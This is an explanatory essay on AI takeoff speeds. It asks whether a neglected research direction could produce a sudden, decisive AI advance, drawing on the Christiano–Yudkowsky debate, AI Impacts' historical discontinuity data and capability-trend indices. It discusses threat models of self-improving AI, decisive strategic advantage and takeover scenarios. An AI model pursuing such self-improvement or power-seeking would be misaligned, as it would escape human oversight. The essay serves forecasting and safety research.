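# Could a decisive AI advance come from a research direction that industry underfunds?

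## The question and the terms it depends on

Almost every leading artificial intelligence (AI) system in 2026 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and so do the agents that write software for hours with little supervision. The strongest LLMs come from a few companies known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs and the technology giants that supply their computers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it on one family of methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of scientists, treats companies' announced data-centre investments as a sign of sustained commitment to scaling, which means improving models by giving them more computing power.

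This report asks whether the most important advance in AI could come from outside the large companies, for example from a university group or a start-up working on an idea that those companies tried once and dropped. It also asks whether such an advance would improve capability gradually, as usual, or suddenly produce a system far ahead of everything on the market. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that rivals take each small profitable step as soon as it becomes possible, which leaves no large step for anyone to take at once. That argument may or may not apply to research that nobody is funding.

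The answer affects how much warning the world would get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a gradual rise in AI capabilities would let researchers test slightly weaker systems first and give governments time to react. After a sudden rise, everyone would have to rely on whatever they had prepared without having seen such systems.

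### How large language models are built

An LLM begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, a great many facts and some ability to reason, because these all help it predict the next token.

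A pretrained network continues text, which isn't the same as doing what a user wants, so developers add a second training stage that relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a broken program. A checker scores each attempt, for example by whether the answer matches or the program's tests pass. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the scientists' assessment, notes that improvements increasingly come from such refinement after the main training run.

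A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a network of 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. As developers use more computing power, or compute, the average penalty falls along a smooth curve with diminishing returns. A firm can therefore estimate how much better a bigger model will be at prediction before paying to train it, though it is harder to say how that translates into useful skill. This partly explains the size of the budgets. Globaia, an organisation that charts global trends, reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020.

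Since September 2024, firms have also used extra compute while a model answers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the first "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate working before they reply. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists three changes from the same few months: heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer, and written-out reasoning. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely, attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to the extra thinking time. It called this largely a one-off gain, because the world cannot build chips fast enough to keep lengthening the thinking at that rate, and reported that analysts therefore expected slower progress. Epoch AI's broadest index had shown no such slowdown by mid-2026.

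All of this is work inside one paradigm, the broad approach that most of a field shares at a given time. Better data or a longer run of reinforcement learning doesn't change the recipe, and even reasoning models kept the pretrained text predictor at their core. A different paradigm would replace the recipe, and it would have to start as a research direction, a line of work with its own methods and assumptions. One candidate is a system that copies the brain's learning algorithm and learns continually from its own experience. Another is a system that searches for short computer programs that explain what it observes. The boundary between paradigms is blurry, and if a firm added either idea to an LLM, people would disagree about whether the result belonged to a new one.

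### Four questions that people run together

Somebody who says that "the next breakthrough will come from outside the big labs" may be making any of several claims. It helps to ask separately:

1. Does a better research direction than the current one exist?
2. Is money missing from it?
3. Would its arrival be a jump or a gradual rise?
4. Would a jump be decisive, and for whom?

Knowing that a better research direction exists settles very little. A direction can be better in the long run but worse for the next ten years, and investors may be right to avoid it in the meantime.

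A research direction is underfunded if it gets less money than its expected value to society would justify, even if it gets a lot. Suppose that trying an idea properly costs $200 million and has a one in fifty chance of producing benefits worth $100 billion. The expected benefit is $2 billion, so the attempt is worthwhile for society. But a firm that could keep only a twentieth of the benefit would expect $100 million, and would sensibly decline. If a charity then puts in $20 million, the direction is still underfunded, but people are working on it. A direction is unpursued if almost nobody is working on it. Most ideas are bad, so plenty of unpursued directions are rightly neglected, and a lack of work on a direction doesn't prove that it is underfunded. However, an advance in an unpursued direction is more likely to surprise outsiders, because they have few or no intermediate results to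 watch.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on what one measures. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose intelligence triples every year, on a scale that nobody yet knows how to measure. When it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200 in a later year, it transforms society. Although the growth rate is constant, nobody living through this would call it gradual. Fast, steady growth and a break in the trend can feel the same to the people experiencing them, and forecasters who disagree about "sudden" progress are sometimes disagreeing about which of the two they mean.

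A decisive advance is one that gives its holder a lead that rivals cannot close before that lead changes who holds economic or military power. Taking most of the market for coding assistants would not qualify. The discoverer may not be the one who ends up with the lead. A large firm could buy the start-up that made the discovery, a government could step in, or the idea could spread so quickly that nobody holds a lead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis of how artificial general intelligence might arrive, suggests that a decisive advantage arguably requires a large jump in progress. A jump may not be necessary, though, because if progress were smooth but ten times faster than today, a rival six months behind would trail by what now counts as five years of progress.

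An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Harrow is an established company that sells translation software, and Finch is a start-up with a different method. An independent tester scores their products each year.

| Year | Harrow | Finch | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 92 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 119 | 120 |
| 3 | 125 | 131 | 131 |
| 4 | 127 | 141 | 141 |

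The crossover, the point at which the new technology first beats the established one on the measure buyers care about, comes soon after year 2. Customers leave, and Harrow fails within a couple of years, which its managers would describe as sudden and unexpected. Throughout, the best translation on the market improves by 10 or 11 points every year, so a plot of that column alone would not show when the lead changed hands. A better direction, perhaps an underfunded one, ruins the market leader without any jump in what the industry as a whole can do.

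In a second version of the story, Finch's method is useless until year 2, when Finch adds one missing piece and the method scores 150. The best available score is then 30 points higher than it would have been, which is three years of progress at the old rate. Harrow hires away two of Finch's engineers and has a matching product by the spring. The industry has made a large jump, but the ranking of firms returns to what it was.

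### Measuring a jump

Calling that leap "three years of progress" follows a convention from AI Impacts. A discontinuity, in the group's usage, happens when a particular advance pushes a measure well above what past progress would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For a measure that rises in a straight line:

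size in years = (new score − score the old trend predicted) ÷ old rate per year

For one that grows by a steady percentage, the sum uses logarithms:

size in years = ln(new value ÷ predicted value) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

In computer chess, for example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth a little over five years of progress at the old rate. That rate is partly a matter of judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally treats earlier progress as either linear or exponential and takes an average, and a different starting point can make the same event look bigger or smaller.

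AI Impacts doesn't count a measure's first rise from zero as a discontinuity, since every measure that starts at zero has one. For example, when the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in a single step. A new kind of AI would be certain to get the first score ever recorded on something, so to count as a discontinuity it has to move a measure on which older systems were already making progress.

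Measuring an advance in years of earlier progress makes it look larger when that progress was slow. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history, found ten events that each amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure has been growing by 1% a year, a sudden doubling equals 70 years of progress. AI has been improving much faster. Globaia reproduces an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that the length of software task AI agents can complete half the time has been doubling every 129 days. A sudden doubling on that measure equals about four months of progress.

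The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, gives the same impression. It combines results from more than fifty tests into one score, on a scale that puts the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the 2025 model GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before that. At the current rate, a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 140 points, but scores rose by only 52 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best model of November 2026. A ten-year threshold would therefore exclude everything short of a revolution. A one-year jump would be like going straight from o3, OpenAI's leading model of April 2025, to GPT-5.5 Pro, which it released in April 2026.

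Smaller jumps than that have probably happened already. At the launch of reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI's newer trend line starts nearly 5 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The slope then more than doubled, which added far more over two years than the jump did. Both changes came from within the dominant paradigm, at one of its richest firms. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with a trend value of about 168, which put it five months ahead of the trend. That gap may be noise, because the score is near the upper edge of the range Epoch AI would expect for the next leading model, and later revisions of the index can shift scores by a few points. Five months still matters in this industry, where by Globaia's count the top score has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023, or about once every four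 months.

Because the trend is so unsteady, a figure in months means little without the rate used to calculate it. A leap of 14 points equals a year of progress at the rate since 2024, 28 months at the rate before that, and perhaps less than six months at the latest rate inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fitted a trend to scores for Anthropic's released and internal models on the company's own version of the index. According to Globaia's figures, the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. Adding other labs' models cuts the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4, and outsiders cannot check how reliable the new rate is because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

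## Why competition is expected to make progress gradual

In February 2018, Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, an influential case for expecting AI to advance without sudden leaps. The debate then was about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful, usually by way of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly any intellectual work that a person can. Christiano (2018) argued that a continuous acceleration spread across a large firm or the wider economy was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group.

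In this debate, even a "slow" takeoff involves much faster economic growth than today's. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, growing a little under 3% a year. Christiano describes slow takeoff as the scenario in which AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems would be transforming the world before the strongest ones arrived.

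### The premises

The argument of 2018 rests on three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself.
2. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be almost as valuable.
3. Many people are trying to build valuable AI.

If all three conditions hold, somebody builds a slightly worse version of any advance before the advance itself. That version had a slightly worse predecessor too, and so on back to products already on sale. Competition therefore smooths progress, because each builder profits from one small step and no large step is left to take.

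Christiano also considered a company that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", to earn six months of enormous profits.

None of this settles what happens with a neglected research direction. Thousands of people can be trying to build valuable AI while hardly any of them work on the approach that turns out to matter. Christiano addressed that gap in September 2021, in a long text chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects a sudden takeoff that kills everyone. MIRI lists the chat's sequels in a series that ran into late November. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss AlphaGo, the program with which the AI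 company DeepMind suddenly overtook all other Go-playing software. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would say that nothing similar could happen with AGI, because by then everyone would already be spending what they could afford. Christiano answered with two more premises:

4. Things on which people have spent little are easier to improve than things on which they have spent a lot.
5. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, people will be spending heavily on all of the relevant technologies.

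The claim about cheap improvements implies that a neglected direction can move fast once somebody pays for it. Only the forecast of heavy spending everywhere rules out a surprise from such a direction. When Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in November, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required the research that leads to world-shaking AI to be in the mainstream rather than "in a weird corner". Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". By "mainstream" he meant that the research would have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. It need not be the most profitable way of doing anything yet, because he expected investors to bet early on methods that might scale well.

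Christiano's forecast of total spending has held up. In 2021 he put AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected trillions eventually, and the industry now spends hundreds of billions. But most of that money goes to LLMs, so whether it covers "all of the relevant technologies" depends on whether the relevant technology is an LLM. Christiano argued that the money would reach the right research because a technique that helps with general problem solving should also help with the things people already use machine learning for, "since it's all the same stuff". A firm would then come across the technique while improving its ordinary products. That seems plausible for a better way of training neural networks, but much less plausible for a system that needs years of development before it can compete with an LLM at anything.

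### Ten billion dollars in a crowded field and an empty one

A simple model shows how much the two added premises matter. Assume that performance rises by a fixed amount each time the total ever spent on a field doubles. Then:

gain = gain per doubling × log₂(1 + new spending ÷ earlier spending)

The assumption is crude but has some support. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reviews findings that most fields progress at a constant rate, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, while the number of researchers grows by orders of magnitude. For instance, about ten times as many people publish astronomy papers as did fifty years earlier. If effort keeps multiplying while progress stays steady, each multiplication must produce about the same amount of progress.

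An extra $10 billion then has very different effects in different fields:

| Spent on the field so far | Doublings from another $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 10.0 |
| $100 million | 6.7 |
| $1 billion | 3.5 |
| $10 billion | 1.0 |
| $100 billion | 0.14 |

The field that has had only $10 million gets about 70 times as many doublings as the one that has had $100 billion. So a neglected field can improve very quickly once it gets money, even if its researchers are no cleverer than those in other fields.

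How far a neglected direction gets depends on where it starts and how much each doubling of total spending improves it, neither of which the model specifies. Suppose that an established direction scores 100 on some test after $100 billion of research, while a neglected one scores 20 after $10 million. If each doubling adds 5 points in the neglected direction, another $10 billion would bring it to about 70, and it would need a total of about $655 billion to reach 100, so investors would have been right to ignore it. If each doubling adds 10 points, the same $10 billion would bring it to about 120, and it would match the established direction after a total of only about $2.6 billion.

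The size of the jump also depends on how fast the money is spent. In the favourable case, with $1 billion a year, the neglected direction scores 87 after one year, 97 after two and 102 after three. It improves very quickly in the first year but overtakes the established direction only in the third, by which time anyone reading its published results has had two years' warning. The best score available anywhere rises only from 100 to 102. If someone spends the whole $10 billion in one year, it rises to 120. A large jump in this model therefore needs a direction with unusually good returns, a backer who spends faster than rivals can react, and enough skilled people to absorb the money. Christiano expected the scarcity of such people to be the main limit on AI spending.

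Yudkowsky said Christiano's view rules out a case where somebody spends $1 billion on the approach that leads to AGI before anybody else has spent $100 million on it, which comes to 3.5 doublings at once. Christiano accepted that his view forbids something like this, though he wanted a more precise statement of it. He also told Yudkowsky that his view "gets more like your view" if people jump from $100 billion of research ever to $1 trillion in a single year, which is also 3.5 doublings.

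### Inventions that do nothing until they work

Yudkowsky mainly objects to the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology is almost as valuable. He denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology can be expected to have even 10% of the impact, and gives a nuclear reactor as one example.

In a pile of uranium, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings that each one causes. After 10,000 rounds, a million splittings shrink to about 45 if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky says an almost critical pile certainly existed about an hour before the first critical pile ran at the University of Chicago in 1942, but it did nothing useful. He expects AI that improves itself to behave similarly, with improvements that die out below some threshold and compound above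 it.

Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. If the final system could transform itself in a day, a system years earlier could have done so in a month and would have taken off first. He expects AI to double the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. On this view, AI overtakes human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, and he saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

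For LLMs, events since then look more like Christiano's account than Yudkowsky's. The faster rise that METR measured in Anthropic's models took place over about a year, while AI took on a growing share of the work. But that record comes from a paradigm with enormous investment at every stage, so we can't tell from it whether a different kind of AI would be mediocre at research for years or skip that period entirely.

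The nuclear bomb and the reactor are different examples that people often confuse. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes between the leap in explosive power and the reactor's abrupt change from inert to reactive. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times more potent. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to a rule with an otherwise great historical record, and says comparably strong arguments about AI would more or less persuade him.

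Physics gave a reason to expect a jump in the power of bombs. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* points out that there are only a few kinds of potential energy, with a huge gap between the chemical and the nuclear. Explosives had to cross that gap in one step, and war is very sensitive to how much energy fits in a bomb. Nuclear power used the same physics without being a major discontinuity, which suggests that a gap in the underlying science produces a jump only in uses that depend on it. Nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. If methods of learning also come in a few distinct kinds with large gaps between them, a neglected kind could be far ahead of everything else when it arrives. Christiano doubts this and asks why AGI should depend on any such "secret sauce".

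Bitcoin is closer to ordinary business. Yudkowsky asked where the earlier cryptocurrency was that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions a year before. He also asked where the forerunner of Amazon was that had 95% of its founder's ideas and 10% of its market value. Christiano answered that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021. He added that he is generally surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case chosen because it succeeded.

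Bitcoin returned vastly more than its development can have cost, so by that standard it is a real surprise. However, while the idea may have arrived all at once, Bitcoin's market value took about twelve years to grow from almost nothing in 2009 to a trillion dollars. This makes it a rather weak example of a sudden jump in value, though it is an excellent example of outsiders creating something that banks and software giants had overlooked.

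Yudkowsky also argued that regulation can make small improvements worthless, using Bitcoin as his example. An electronic currency 10% better than its predecessors would have been useless, he said, because governments had already made such currencies illegal. Only a design good enough to get around them was worth anything. He thinks much of the economy works this way, so a dangerous AI could appear before similar but weaker systems had earned much money. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and much else, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse. But he came away thinking that they disagreed less about markets than he had supposed, because Yudkowsky didn't especially expect anyone to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable model, only with a hugely powerful one.

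Yudkowsky expects prototypes to be much more advanced than anything commercially available. Rivals copy what they can see making money, so a powerful prototype that has never been on sale gives them less to copy. This weakens one reason for expecting rivals to narrow the gap early.

### AlphaGo and what sudden money can do

AlphaGo combined techniques that AI researchers mostly knew already. Yudkowsky points out that the strength of the best Go program still jumped sharply above its trend, however gradually those techniques had accumulated.

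Christiano attributes the break in Go progress to increased spending. Zen, one of the leading earlier programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer, and then a large laboratory entered the field. He uses "pull an AlphaGo" to describe the state of the art passing from an individual programmer to a large lab, and he thinks even that jump amounted to only a few years of progress. As an invented example, if earlier Go programs had cost $2 million altogether and DeepMind added $62 million, total spending would have doubled five times. A field that had already absorbed $100 billion would need another $3.1 trillion to double five times. Christiano admits that he didn't know the history of computer Go in much detail and was predicting what a plot of playing strength against research spending would show.

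His explanation is convincing as far as it goes, but it implies that heavy spending on a broad category doesn't rule out a jump in one part of it. Companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind began, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's specialised chips behind it was trying to build AlphaGo. Yudkowsky argued that pointing to the trillions going into AI is no better an answer than pointing to those billions would have been in AlphaGo's case. When he and Christiano took up the subject a few days later, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano agreed that investment in better software gives no reason to think fast progress at Go is impossible. But he denies that the part of AI that leads to transformative AI will be as neglected as Go was.

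The November conversation applied this to a new case, EfficientZero, a system that had just learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. It built on MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system. By an outside estimate, the most data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Yudkowsky thought this result might falsify Christiano's view, since it seemed to be a big leap in a kind of research that DeepMind took seriously.

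Christiano wasn't much impressed by MuZero's fourfold gain. By his rough guesses, the same measure had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold one year earlier, so the new gain was not far out of line. The previous record belonged to a small academic group, and as far as he could tell MuZero's developers had not been aiming for it. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, he would have given a new team of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress. He stressed that his claims were about what typically happens. He is surprised by giant jumps in fields where many people are making slow, steady progress, and he generally expects many people to be trying in fields that are worth a lot of money.

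Other participants raised details that fit Christiano's account less well. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, said that one of EfficientZero's main improvements seemed "super obvious" and that people had been discussing it around 2018. It made the system learn from its errors in predicting what it would see next, which gives far more information than the score alone. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked why DeepMind would neglect such work if it regarded learning from little experience as important to AGI. Christiano didn't find the two-hour Atari problem very interesting himself, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind felt the same way. If it did, a simple and useful idea went unused for about three years because nobody at one of the world's richest AI laboratories had made performance on that problem a priority.

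Christiano thinks that the more important an advance is, the less neglected its field tends to be. He put EfficientZero at the neglected end of a range, followed by the language models of 2016, and said that everything close to transformative AI would lie far beyond the crowded end. He estimated that even the language models of 2021 had a thousand to ten thousand times less investment than semiconductors. He leaves plenty of room for outsiders in the middle of the range, and found it quite plausible, for example, that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate. A big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view, and a single example would be enough to do so near transformative AI.

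### Whether anyone notices in time

A new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, which Christiano thinks gives investors time to fund it before it pulls ahead. In comments on the debate, he agreed that there are often several ways to do something and that the one improving faster often wins. In small fields, nobody pays attention until it has won. In large ones, he thinks, people normally start investing well before the new technology overtakes the old one, often a significant fraction of what the old one receives. His examples include solar power, digital computers and early automobiles, and he expects the same pattern if some other AI technology replaces deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which LLMs depend. The main exception he allows is a large private project that works in secret, whose gradual progress would look like a jump to everyone outside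 it.

As Christiano understood the history, automobiles displaced horses slowly, and many bad automobiles were built well before usable ones. A commenter objected that a poor start makes a late surprise more likely, because a new technology attracts less money while it is worse than the old one, which leaves more room for rapid improvement when people switch. On this view, the crude early automobiles did little to prepare people whose wealth was in horses.

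Both of them could be describing the invented direction that rose from 20 to 102 in three years. Whether its rise counts as a surprise depends on whether anyone was watching while it was still behind, and on how early its poor results showed that it was improving faster. If the same rise had taken three months, investors would have had the same information but almost no time to use it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects something like this from the next paradigm, with very little further research between its first impressive results and a superhuman system.

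Yudkowsky doubts that investors act on what they could know, even when they have years to do so. He argues that competition makes progress gradual only if the path to AGI is visible, many powerful people recognise how profitable it is, and they are already acting on that knowledge. In such a world, companies would have built the right kind of vaccine factories before Covid-19, because somebody would have calculated what they would earn in a pandemic, but no company had done so. He allows that AI could turn out like chipmaking, where competitors make many small innovations along a path they can all see, but he objects that Christiano treats this as the normal case.

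### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example comes from evolution rather than technology. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. If AI development resembles evolution, a modest change to an unremarkable system might produce something vastly more capable.

Christiano regards the analogy to human evolution as the best argument for fast takeoff, but he still finds it weak because evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and features that nobody is targeting often change quickly. He says a weak AI will look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its designers will have been trying to make it useful from the start.

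Yudkowsky answered that the example is still evidence about what can be built. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet it turned an animal adapted to the life of an ape into one that could eventually build spaceships. He concluded that at least one small change to at least one kind of mind opens up a huge range of abilities at once. *Takeoff speeds* gives reasons why AI might take a smoother path, but in his view it doesn't show that the smoother path comes first.

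Later discussion returned to research effort. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but reports only a small update towards very fast takeoff and notes that even Christiano's version is much faster than any mainstream view. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)…* thought it likely that simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain would make it much better at accumulating culture, since humans evolved somehow. The commenter suggested that what matters for AI is whether people would fail to find such changes. Evolution had no foresight and could miss a valuable change for millions of years. AI developers have foresight but limited budgets, so a simple change to a system that almost nobody works on can also go undiscovered for a long time.

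Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a related puzzle in a later session with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He imagined an algorithm within reach of present-day researchers that differs from current approaches and can do scientific reasoning at about a human level without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, so he was confused about what the historical rarity of high-impact innovations was supposed to add. The best answer is probably that this rarity is evidence about whether the algorithm exists. If powerful algorithms of this sort were common, the history of technology should contain more inventions like them. But the evidence is only statistical, and anybody with specific reasons to believe in a particular algorithm could reasonably give it less weight.

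### Was flight a crowded field?

All of these replies assume that one can tell a crowded field from an empty one. A reader commenting on a later instalment of the debate pointed out that whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. When the Wright brothers began, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Similarly, a successful start-up may be alone in its niche but part of a software industry with millions of workers.

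This makes Christiano's view hard to test. If a small group built transformative AI using some unfamiliar "Technology X", his defenders could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so a jump was to be expected. A theory that people can defend this way after any outcome gives little guidance beforehand.

Another commenter replied that one should look at all start-ups together, including the many that fail. If investing in them earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would clearly be missing something, but a return of 10% would look like ordinary compensation for risk. The first reader was not persuaded, because the average return can be fair even if a rare company changes everything. That seems arithmetically right to me, and it matters most where one success could be decisive.

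A third commenter suggested a way to think about the boundary. Progress in a narrow field is jumpy, but the jumps mostly cancel out when averaged over many such fields. Start-ups seem to grow explosively compared with an individual's savings but not compared with the world economy, and no start-up had gone from nothing to a value of a trillion dollars in less than a decade. The reader who had raised the problem liked this answer but asked how to do the averaging. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, might be a small jump when averaged over all branches of military technology, but it still had an outsized effect on the world.

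Christiano himself draws the boundary around a task people care about, even one as broad as making money, and includes every method of doing it. A surprise is then a case where a method few people are working on rapidly overtakes the best existing one. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. Elsewhere in the comments, he guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, and less on the problems they care about most.

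Under that rule, the Wright brothers did not cause a jump in transport, though they did cause one in powered heavier-than-air flight, where the previous record was close to nothing. Their first flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and for years afterwards a train was a far better way to reach another city. The rule is sensible for forecasting what customers will be able to buy. It is less helpful if the danger or military value of a new AI comes from something no customer has yet asked for.

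Christiano was not certain that progress would be gradual. Replying to the same reader, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output does not double over four years before it first doubles in one. He gave a 10–20% chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

The reader also questioned whether crowds make progress smooth. Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract many people because ordinary talent is enough to make them, while fields that offer only a few large discoveries attract few people because most who try will find nothing. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly even if crowding had no effect on smoothness, and a sudden increase in funding for a field of rare, large discoveries would bring the discoveries sooner without making them smaller.

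## Progress on measures firms target and on measures they do not

In his reply to the chimpanzee example, Christiano concedes that traits nobody is selecting for can improve suddenly in engineering as well as in evolution: "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". In the same passage, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, he concludes that the usefulness of AI will probably improve more steadily, because developers will aim for it.

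This claim is narrower than "AI will advance without jumps". Competition smooths progress on targeted measures, the quantities that firms are paid to improve, such as useful work per dollar. It is no reason to expect smooth progress on anything else. An AI system's ability to break into computer networks could jump while its value to customers rose at the usual rate, and this would not contradict Christiano's argument.

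Yudkowsky doubts even the narrower claim. In the 2021 transcript of his discussion with Christiano, he says this reply is at its core an argument from ignorance, which holds that evolution was doing one thing and AI developers will be doing another, so perhaps progress will be smooth this time. He wanted a specific account of how investment turns into results, and thought Christiano was assuming smoothness by default. The history of technology offers a way to check that assumption.

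### Thirty-eight trends

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected cases in which a technology seemed to have advanced suddenly. Its researchers drew on their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They found usable historical data for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. They recorded every jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and judged case by case whether it stood out clearly from the trend, which was often uneven.

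*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that produced clear jumps of more than a century of progress, and 53 others whose jumps were smaller or less certain. The large, clear jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of records. They were so big that they still supplied 14% of all progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

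The researchers also sorted the trends by type of measure. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is good to have but falls well short of the whole point of the activity. A "performance" measure, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, roughly captures that point.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of over ten years, per trend | Jumps of over a century, per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
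| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with an average of 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Christiano's claim predicts this pattern if engineers and their customers care more about overall performance than about any single feature.

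This evidence doesn't test the claim, though, because nobody measured how much effort went into each trend. Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. The researchers also chose trends that seemed to contain jumps, so the rates of jumps they found are at best upper limits for technology in general. They may have picked product features that were especially prone to jumps. The three measures closest to overall value showed no jumps, partly because the data were too poor to reveal any.

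Some of the 88 recorded jumps are also counted more than once or depend on the choice of curve. Four overlapping measures of tall structures had five to eight jumps each, so the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa appear several times. Two measures of Royal Navy ships had 17 jumps between them, but all 17 disappear if one extrapolates the ships' growth along an accelerating curve instead of a straight line or a steady percentage. Without these two subjects, the other product features would still have somewhere between two and four jumps each, so the contrast remains but is smaller than in the headline figures.

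Individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun sent shells about 42 kilometres up, which was 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. The army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the altitude was a by-product of the range. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead on size by the usual method. Its size was only worth money if its owners could fill it, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years.

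Records for the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic are the closest thing to a test of whether attention affects how often a measure jumps. From 1841 to 1909, the record belonged to liners competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest ship in regular service. The data for those 68 years contain one jump, equal to about ten years of progress. The 55 years from 1919 to 1974 contain five, and by then people seem to have cared less about the record. For instance, the fastest subsonic airliner crossing took place in 1979 in an aircraft built in 1965, so somebody could probably have set that record much earlier. AI Impacts considers this weak support for the idea that measures jump more when they get less attention. The evidence is weak because aircraft replaced ships in the same period, and a new kind of vehicle might have caused jumps however closely people were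 watching.

### Thresholds

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. That was about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts sizes the jump at 351 years, which implies that liners had been gaining about 0.23 knots a year:

(106 − 26) knots ÷ 0.23 knots per year ≈ 350 years

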